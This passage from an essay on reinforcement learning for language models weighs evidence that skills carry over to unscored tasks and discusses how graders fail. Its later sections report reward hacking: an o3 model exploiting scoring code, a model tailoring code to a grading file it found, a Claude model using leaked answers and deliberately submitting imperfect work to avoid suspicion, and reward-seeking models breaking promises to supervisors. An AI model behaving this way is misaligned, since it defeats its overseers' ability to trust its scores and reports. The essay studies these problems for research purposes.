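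Patel's most practical objection is that carry-over is hard to measure. OpenAI's researchers needed feedback from real use to learn that GPT-4.5 was disappointing. It is even harder to tell whether a new model has become better at politics or at running a business, since no simulation can reproduce a trade negotiation and a real one takes months. Poor carry-over could go unnoticed. Greenblatt would keep some tasks out of training as a check, test models on unfamiliar jobs lasting a few days, and extrapolate from the results.

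He added that the world could change radically even if skills carried over poorly to politics. Models that excelled at designing chips, robots and factories could build much of a new economy. Patel compared them to visitors to the 18th century who don't know how to operate in Parliament but can build steamships and machine guns. This argument makes carry-over less important but doesn't show whether it happens.

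### What each side predicts

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well models do on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think most measures of progress towards AI that automates AI research cover only the part that is easy to verify. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote about open-ended research they had done. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

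Skills can carry over a lot even as the gap between scored and unscored tasks grows. Suppose scored training raises a model from 40 to 80 on tasks like those it practised, and from 30 to 45 on work that nobody scored. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but the unscored work still gains 15 points, as Greenblatt would expect. Rejected papers likewise show how good the agents are now, but give little evidence of whether training on other tasks has improved them.

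The views differ on how the gain on unscored work will change. If Greenblatt is right, it should grow as developers add more varied environments and extend to jobs unlike any of those environments. If Patel's doubts are justified, it should shrink towards nothing for long tasks that depend on other people, however varied the training. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, it will keep falling behind the gain on scored tasks.

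### Practice in one subject, tests in another

The simplest experiment trains a model in one subject and tests it in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* with Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a piece of code does without running it. They trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from a single subject and others on all 18,000 combined, then compared each copy with its starting model on 13 tests.

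Scores in mathematics, programming and science tended to improve even when the model had trained on something else, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model had trained on them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text covers the first three subjects heavily, so almost any practice at reasoning brings out skills the model partly learned in pretraining. Within the same subject, scores also rose more on easy tests than on hard ones. The researchers chose the version of each model with the best average over all 13 tests, which slightly favours versions whose skills carried over.

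If that explanation is right, it supports Greenblatt's argument in some fields and weakens it in others. People have written a great deal about essays, contract law and business strategy, so models may have learned a lot about them that other training can bring out. Far less has been published about how TSMC runs its production lines.

Training on harder problems can reduce carry-over. In a separate comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, training on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers who choose problems to maximize performance in one subject may therefore lose some of the gains in others.

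Cheng, Hao and colleagues also trained a model on all of Guru and compared it with three others built from the same starting model. The table gives scores in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The last two tests fall outside Guru's six subjects.

| Test | Guru (six subjects) | General-Reasoner (mostly science and mathematics) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) |
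|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 17.5 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 58.1 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra Puzzle) | 39.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 74.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 | 50.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 35.8 | 39.6 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Mixed unseen tasks (LiveBench) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 12.6 | 15.2 |

Broad training brought large gains on the subjects it included but no clear advantage on the two tests outside them. The 32-billion-parameter version did better, scoring 34.3% on LiveBench against about 28.5% for two models trained on mathematics, though it only tied with the better of them on IFEval. These results are weak evidence for or against varied training, because the models also differed in how much they trained and on what. Six subjects is also far fewer than the thousands of environments that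 Greenblatt and the founders of Mechanize have in mind.

Newer experiments also show that carry-over depends on which tasks are paired. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers four subjects and compares mathematical bounds on accuracy instead of raw scores. In nine of the twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject, the trained model improved on the starting model. Training on mathematics carried over most widely, while training on writing database queries made the model about four points worse at mathematics.

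Negotiation is closer to the work that Patel worries about. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in one negotiating setting at a time and tested it in six. Training on one price-haggling task raised the model's score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised its score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Outside such close pairs, the effects were small. The model mostly learned haggling and interviewing separately, though they look like one skill to a person. Training on job interviews, which helped in other settings more than most training did, raised scores in the other five by an average of only 0.026.

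One result supports Greenblatt more strongly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning only on command-line sessions raised the model's score there from 32.8 to 47.0. Its predictions also improved for software projects (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5). The paper concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments behave. But the gains elsewhere appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early for new knowledge. The model may instead have learned a better way of setting out its predictions, which would help in every environment.

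### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Researchers have studied carry-over from mathematics most closely. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, with a score for the correct answer. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. They summarised carry-over in a *transferability index*. For a group g of tests, they averaged the relative gains,

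$$\Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}}-R_b^{\text{start}}}{R_b^{\text{start}}},\qquad \text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}},$$

where B_g is the set of tests in the group and R_b is the score on test b. An index of 100 means that the group improved, in relative terms, as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means that it got worse.

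After reinforcement learning, the model's index was 79.6 for other reasoning tests, such as programming and medicine, and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The copy trained to imitate long worked solutions scored −41.2 on the tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output much less than imitation did, mostly by altering how often it used words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so".

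However, the index overstates the carry-over. It divides each gain by the starting score, so a test with a low starting score can dominate the average. The model went from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a planning test, which counts as a relative gain of 511%. The index for other reasoning falls to about 15 without ACPBench, and the index for the second group falls to about 5 without CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage.

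*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the planning gain was not real. It reports that the same starting model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, compared with 10.7% in the earlier test. The earlier score was probably so low because many of the untrained model's answers were in a format the test could not parse. Training on mathematics had taught the model to finish with a clear answer, which is useful but has little to do with planning.

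Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to train both that model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions. These are some of the scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
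| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Handling harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

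Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but lowered its score for following precise instructions further, to 56.7%. Imitation lowered that score far more, to 22.0%.

The two studies of Qwen also contradict each other. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training raised its HaluEval score from 35.7% to 40.7% and left its IFEval score practically unchanged. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found clear losses on both. Both studies used the same starting model and the same source of problems, but the training runs went differently, with one model reaching 55.7% on the 2024 AIME and the other 33.1%. A single run evidently can't show whether training on one subject helps or harms performance on another.

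### How the same practice can help and harm

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for this mixture of gains and losses. They suppose that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that training changes mainly which strategy it picks. With a single training problem x and a new problem x′, the probability of picking strategy z changes according to

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

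where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. If c is 0, nothing carries over. With many training problems, the factors multiply.

Suppose the model can either calculate at length or answer directly. On the training problem, practice doubles the probability of calculating from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts that of answering directly from 0.6 to 0.2. On the new problem, the model starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and c is 0.5. The weights become 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 and 0.7 × √(1/3) ≈ 0.40, so the model now calculates about 51% of the time. Similarity determines how much of the habit carries over, but whether the habit helps depends on the new problem. If the problem needs calculation, the model's chance of choosing the right approach has risen from 30% to 51%. If it needs a direct answer, that chance has fallen from 70% to 49%.

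Qwen's answers showed signs of such shifts. One programming question was to find where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the starting model's answers compared the positions pair by pair. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no programming problems, 11 of the model's 16 answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range left to search. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect if training concentrates on favoured strategies.

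The theory greatly simplifies by assuming that a model's set of strategies and its measure of similarity are fixed. It still points to a risk for work outside the scored subjects. A model that has learned to pursue a single definite answer may do so even when a client needs several options or when the right reply is a question.

### Conversation, facts and judgement

When skills carry over to programming or science, they move from one kind of checkable reasoning to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the larger step to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts, varying only the prompts and the type of reward. They compared these with General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions. All scores are percentages.

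| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| 230,000 questions, answer check (General-Reasoner) | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
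| 5,000 chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics made the model better at conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, it produced 45% of the gain from training on conversation (25.6 of 56.9 points), and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning basic habits, such as giving an orderly answer, because the starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant. The shares were similar for a larger starting model with 8 billion parameters, at 43% and 59%.

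General-Reasoner was trained on far more questions, from many subjects, but scored about the same on conversation as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Replacing the answer check with a reward model also made little difference when the prompts were mathematics problems, presumably because good answers to them differ so little in other ways. The large gains came when the prompts were open-ended and the whole reply was scored. In this step, skills did carry over, but the gains soon leveled off well below what direct training achieved.

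Skills carried over almost completely in the other direction. The model trained only on conversation came within a point of the mathematics-trained one on both MATH500 and HumanEval, though it did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems. This is encouraging for the use of judge models as graders, since such broad training may not lower scores much on other tasks. The order of training mattered, however, as mathematics training after conversation training cut the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

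Both conversation tests measure how often a language model judge picks one reply over another. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ranking stayed the same, but the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for conversation training. Neither judge's scores measure whether an editor would publish an essay or whether a client should follow a piece of advice.

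Results on factual reliability are harder to interpret. HaluEval scores rose in one study of mathematics training and fell in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' imitation-trained models scored 0.0 on it, probably because the test failed to parse their answers rather than because every answer was wrong. Answer format could also account for part of the seven-point loss. The drop in Qwen's handling of harmful requests is more credible because it appeared on two separate tests. Both models' training rewarded only correct answers and included nothing to maintain their caution.

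Judgement includes knowing when to give up a conclusion. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes experiments that used examples from one of four domains at a time to fine-tune models to revise their beliefs when the supporting evidence was withdrawn. The models improved most, and most consistently, in the domain they had trained on. Improvement in the other three varied with the model and the pair of training and test domains, and the paper concludes that the models had not learned a general procedure for revising beliefs. People would probably expect this skill to carry over between domains, though reinforcement learning might give different results from fine-tuning.

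*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. None of the benchmarks in the four main studies tests it, although there is a specific reason to expect harm. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing then pays when the chance p of being right satisfies

$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

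With a penalty of c = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With an ordinary pass-or-fail score, c is 0 and any guess is worth making. One of the checkers that Yin and colleagues used gave −0.5 to a response with no final answer but 0 to a wrong one, so declining to answer was the worst choice. Whether a habit of guessing learned on such problems carries over to medical or legal questions is still unknown, but it would be easy to test.

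### What better frontier models can't tell us

Greenblatt is right that models have become much better at essays and advice since GPT-4. But AI companies changed nearly everything else in the same period. Write the improvement in some field that has no automatic check as

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}+\Delta_{\text{direct}}+\Delta_{\text{carry-over}},$$

where the middle term covers every kind of training aimed at that field, such as expert examples, rubrics, reward models and users' ratings. Outsiders can observe only the total. A large one fits Greenblatt's account, but it would also fit a world with no carry-over in which companies had simply bought better essays and trained on better rubrics.

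The middle term is unlikely to be small. InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained on learned rewards for general requests, and Greenblatt himself says developers can do a bit of training on essay quality. If such rewards count as scoring, hardly any popular use of a chatbot is unscored. The fields where models have visibly improved are therefore also the ones where companies had most reason to train them directly.

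Persistent weaknesses are just as ambiguous, because a model that started low enough can gain a great deal from carry-over and still fall short of a professional standard. When maintainers reject code that passed its tests, or Epoch AI's staff send back a report, they are judging the model's level of ability, not how much it improved. Patel's planned comparison of datasets and training methods won't settle whether skills carry over either, because it doesn't keep any field out of training.

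### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would start with copies of one model and withhold whole domains from every kind of reward. To withhold legal work, for example, the developer would have to remove its unit tests and answer keys, along with any legal questions in the preference data behind its reward models, in its rubrics, in its users' ratings and in worked examples added after pretraining. The developer would also have to remove closely related tasks, since the negotiation study showed how much training on one haggling task can teach a model about another. Pretraining could stay as it is, because all the copies would share it.

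The developer would then train four copies for the same number of attempts. A *narrow* copy would practise only mathematics and programming. A *broad* copy would practise in thousands of varied environments outside the withheld domains. A *full* copy would practise on the broad mixture plus the withheld domains, which the developer would score as well as it could. The last copy would train on the broad mixture with random scores, because some apparent carry-over may come from the training process itself. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite several studies in which models improved at mathematics after training with wrong or random labels.

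The withheld domains should differ in how much people have written about them, because the Guru results suggest that this matters. History essays would be a good choice for a well-documented domain, and the internal procedures of a specialised industry for a little-documented one. Experts in each domain would grade the work without knowing which copy produced it, and would mark factual accuracy and judgement separately from style. The models would also state their confidence in particular claims, so that graders could check their calibration. Human graders can also recognise a good answer in an unexpected format.

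With S for the average grade in a withheld domain, the result would be

$$\text{carry-over share}=\frac{S_{\text{broad}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{start}}}.$$

If the starting model scores 40, the broad copy 52 and the full copy 60, carry-over has produced 60% of the gain from direct training. If Greenblatt is right, this share should be high and the broad copy should clearly beat the narrow one. If the broad copy did no better than the narrow copy, that would be strong evidence against the idea that variety teaches a model to learn on the job. A share near zero would mean developers have to find a way to score each domain they care about. But if the full copy also barely improved, the test would show only that the developer's scores for that domain were poor.

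Yin and colleagues' experiment has part of this structure, with mathematics as the narrow training and conversation as the withheld domain. It lacks a broadly trained copy, expert graders and tasks longer than a single reply. The grading would be affordable. About 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that experts prefer one copy's work 55% of the time instead of 50%, and about 190 would give the same chance of detecting a 60% preference. At the pace of the experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues, 780 comparisons would take about 1,750 hours for each domain. Each copy would also need several training runs, given how far two runs on the same mathematics problems have diverged.

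The training is the expensive part, and only a large AI company has the thousands of environments that the broad copy needs. Such a company could run the test on one of its smaller models, though skills might carry over differently in larger ones. It could also vary the length of the withheld tasks, from an hour to a day to a week, and see how quickly the share falls. That would help test Greenblatt's extrapolation from short jobs to long ones, but nobody could run the comparison on a job like Patel's example of persuading a president, which allows only one attempt.

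## Whether scores stay accurate once a model trains on them

Carry-over reduces the number of tasks that need a score, but all four views still depend on some scores being accurate. A score that ranks work correctly before training can become inaccurate afterwards, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including work that the grader overrates by mistake.

OpenAI published a well-known example in 2016. It trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average. Points had been a reasonable measure of how well people raced because people were trying to finish.

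### Two kinds of grading error

A grader can reject good work or accept bad work. Suppose it rejects a share a of good attempts and accepts a share b of bad ones, and that these errors are random. If a share p of the attempts are good, the average score is

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b=b+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

With a = 20% and b = 10%, this comes to 0.1 + 0.7p. Any change in the weights that raises p also raises the score, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, though only 70% as hard. Random errors at these rates mostly waste computing power.

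Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. A test that requires a particular function name rejects every solution that uses another one, and a test that doesn't include an empty list accepts every program that crashes on one. The table uses the same two error rates as before but ties each error to a particular strategy. It assumes that training continues until the model uses only accepted strategies, in their original proportions. The figures are percentages of attempts.

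| Strategy | Ordinary task, before → after | Hard task, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | 40 → 89 | 4 → 30 |
| Sound, rejected | 10 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Unsound, accepted | 5 → 11 | 9.5 → 70 |
| Unsound, rejected | 45 → 0 | 85.5 → 0 |
| All accepted work (the score) | 45 → 100 | 13.5 → 100 |
| All good work | 50 → 89 | 5 → 30 |

The model stops using the wrongly rejected strategy, even though it works and might be the better choice on another task, and uses the wrongly accepted one more often. It still improves a great deal on the ordinary task, but on the hard task 70% of its work ends up unsound despite a perfect score. Good attempts at the hard task were so rare at the start that, with a 10% false acceptance rate, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered them.

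Developers look for tasks that the model only occasionally passes, which makes this problem worse. If a test rejects every sound solution, the model never passes and developers will probably drop the task. But if the model passes the same test by some trick in 3% of its attempts, the task looks difficult but learnable, and every success the model learns from uses the trick.

### Faulty tests and cheating in code

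The best evidence on wrongly rejected code comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

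In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to pylint, a code-checking tool. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a solution without that function failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the task description didn't ask for. One such task came from a SymPy contribution that fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

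OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. Training collections are much larger, and language models often screen them, so their tests are unlikely to be better.

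METR's study of maintainers rarely found good work among the changes that tests rejected. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding arises because METR asked whether particular changes were good, while OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a good one. A faulty test doesn't change the result when a model gets the task wrong anyway, so as models improve, faulty tests will cause a larger share of their failures.

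Some models passed the faulty tests because they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI was evaluating the model, but in training, such a test would reward the model for recalling the project's history and guessing what the tests check.

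Checkers also reject correct answers in mathematics, where a program that compares answers as text will mark 0.5 wrong if the key has 1/2. Format alone can have a large effect on scores, and it probably did on the planning test where the same untrained model scored so differently in two studies. A model trained with a strict checker will quickly learn to write answers in the expected form. This is harmless, but it makes the model's early progress look like better reasoning.

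False acceptance is harder to count because the work has already passed. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing code, and most of that rejected code showed no sign that the model had tried to cheat. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 had deliberately exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The rate was 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The two sets also differ in other ways, and newer models may behave differently.

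### Over-optimised judges

A judge model can agree closely with experts on ordinary answers and still fail once a model trains against it. Suppose a judge overrates a rare kind of answer that says nothing useful but confidently calls itself excellent. The starting model produces three kinds of answer, with these invented figures.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Judge's score | True quality |
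|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Empty but confident | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

With the drift penalty introduced earlier, training to the optimum multiplies each response's share by e^(score/β), then rescales so the shares sum to 1. A smaller β lets the model drift further from its starting point to raise the score.

| β | Average judge's score | Average true quality | Share of empty answers |
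|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 35% |
| 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 89% |

Both columns rise at first because the model is mostly replacing ordinary answers with good ones. Then empty answers replace the good ones, and true quality collapses while the judge's score keeps rising. Checking the judge beforehand would probably not reveal the flaw, because a sample of 100 answers from the starting model has a 90% chance of containing no empty ones.

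In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. As a language model trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell. Among the smaller reward models, those with more parameters stayed more accurate. The researchers could measure the gap cleanly because they could get a "true" score for any answer, but that score came from a model rather than from human raters.

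The rubric studies contain milder signs of the same thing. For example, the research plans in Goel and colleagues' study grew more complex with training. Experts still preferred those plans overall, so training had not gone far enough to undo the benefit.

A model's scores can become unreliable when it judges without criteria and its weights change during training. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and trained it on the ratings for 600 steps. Sixty runs from the same starting point produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and at least one learned to reply that it had produced a complete draft deserving full marks. The training rewarded answers that received high ratings, not the act of giving high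 ratings. But each update also changed the judge's weights, so its standards could drift along with the answers. A fixed judge with a detailed rubric would be much harder to fool this way.

### What the remedies achieve

Yu and colleagues point out that a grader's consistent mistakes only add noise when it scores a fixed set of answers, but create an incentive to exploit them when a model trains on the scores. Their method divides each rubric between programs and a judge, and includes several defences against this.

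The model that extracts answers isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy it. The judge never sees the image that the question is about, because it might work out the answer itself and give credit to a response that never stated it. The extracting model may not give the program a yes-or-no verdict to check, because the score would then depend on a model's opinion while being presented as a program's check. Yu and colleagues also rewrote many multiple-choice questions as open ones, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. This reduced the share of multiple-choice questions in one training set from 31.8% to 8.8% before further filtering.

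In audits, program checks and hidden information reduced false acceptances without making the scoring less accurate. The method gained 0.8 to 1.7 points over checking the final answer alone, but that comparison doesn't show how much each defence contributed.

Yu and colleagues also trained the judge before using it, and it reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. If a rubric has ten criteria and the errors are independent, the judge would get all ten right about 60% of the time. The judge learned from the median verdict of several leading models, so it would have learned any mistake most of them share.

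Developers can instead keep retraining the judge as the model's answers change. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that collecting all their human comparisons at the start of training could cause problems. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons during training let people mark down such behaviour once it appeared. Retraining takes extra computing power, and it works only if the people providing the new labels can see the fault.

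Stopping early means ending training before the judge's scores become unreliable, on the assumption that they eventually will. DeepSeek limited R1's preference-based rewards for this reason. Yu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps over a run of 1,000 and kept the version with the best average on their 15 benchmarks, because performance tended to decline late in training. The decline was worse with the answer check alone than with the fuller rubric, which suggests that checking answers exactly with a program doesn't prevent the harm from training too long. Choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality independent of the judge, and much open-ended work has none. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point doesn't remove this difficulty, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty affected true quality much as stopping early did.

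Hiding the tests prevents a model from writing code to fit them, and METR's figures suggest that this matters a great deal. But it works only if the model can't find the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, includes a transcript in which a model found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution to avoid suspicion, so a developer watching for implausibly high scores would have missed it.

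### Models that think about the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on its conclusion. The boat in CoastRunners is an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it was unaware of being scored. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly. For example, it might consider faking a test result, decide that the grader would probably notice, and do the work properly instead. Meinke, a researcher at Apollo, worries about what such a model does when it believes that the grader is absent or easy to fool.

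This worry bears directly on the plan to train models in thousands of environments. Each program or game has its own tricks, but every environment has a grader, so a habit of working out what the grader wants could pay off in all of them. A toy model from March 2026 makes the argument precise. Let p be the probability that a model thinks about its grader during an attempt. Let s be its average score when it does and l its average score when it relies on ordinary skill. Its expected score in one environment is

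$$J=p\,s+(1-p)\,l,$$

and training changes the log-odds of thinking about the grader, log(p/(1−p)), at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(s-l).$$

Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 1% of attempts, and that doing so raises its average score from 0.5 to 0.6. Training then pushes the model towards the habit with a strength of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001. Training also improves the model's ordinary skill, and the same calculation gives that push a strength of 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25. With equal learning rates, ordinary skill grows about 250 times as fast as the habit at first. The model's average score without the habit can therefore reach 0.6 and remove the advantage before the habit spreads.

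If the model trains in 1,000 such environments, and the habit of thinking about the grader carries over completely between them while ordinary skills don't carry over at all, the push towards the habit is 1,000 times as large, about 1. Each ordinary skill still gets only 0.25 from its own environment, so the habit can now outcompete the ordinary skills. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments gave the same general result under less uniform conditions. The rarer the habit was at the start, the more environments it took to make it common.

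The result depends heavily on the assumption about carry-over. If ordinary skills transfer as well as the habit of thinking about the grader, more varied training strengthens both and gives the habit no special advantage. Arithmetic and careful planning, for example, are also useful in many environments. Greenblatt's hope that varied training will teach general competence and the fear that it will teach reward-seeking therefore both depend on how far skills carry over compared with the habit. The toy model also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that a model can improve at one without improving at the other, although in practice a model that understands its grader still has to know how to program.

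Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces the toy model with a more general framework called *trait selection decomposition*. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, a budget of 10,000 attempts gives each of ten environments 1,000 attempts, but each of 1,000 environments only ten. A skill that works in only one environment then gets little practice, while a strategy that works in all of them still gets all 10,000 attempts.

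### Measuring reward-seeking

It is hard to measure whether real models become reward-seeking, because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score behave the same whenever the grader rewards helping. Asking a model to choose between the user and the grader doesn't distinguish the two well either. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it predicted that the test's graders would reward that choice.

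Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, with no mention of either preference. If f is one of the two styles, G the grader and D the developer, the measure is

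$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G\text{ likes }f,\ D\text{ dislikes }f)-\text{rate}_f(G\text{ dislikes }f,\ D\text{ likes }f).$$

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both copies had read about both styles, so any effect of familiarity should cancel out.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, more strongly in some than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the opposing parties were the user and the developer, or either of them and a fictional European law, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient.

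Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which the task then turned out to require. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

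The late version was either more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it believed about its grader. A developer who tested it only where honesty seemed to be rewarded would have seen a clear improvement. In a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, the late version's behaviour again depended much more on its beliefs than the early version's did.

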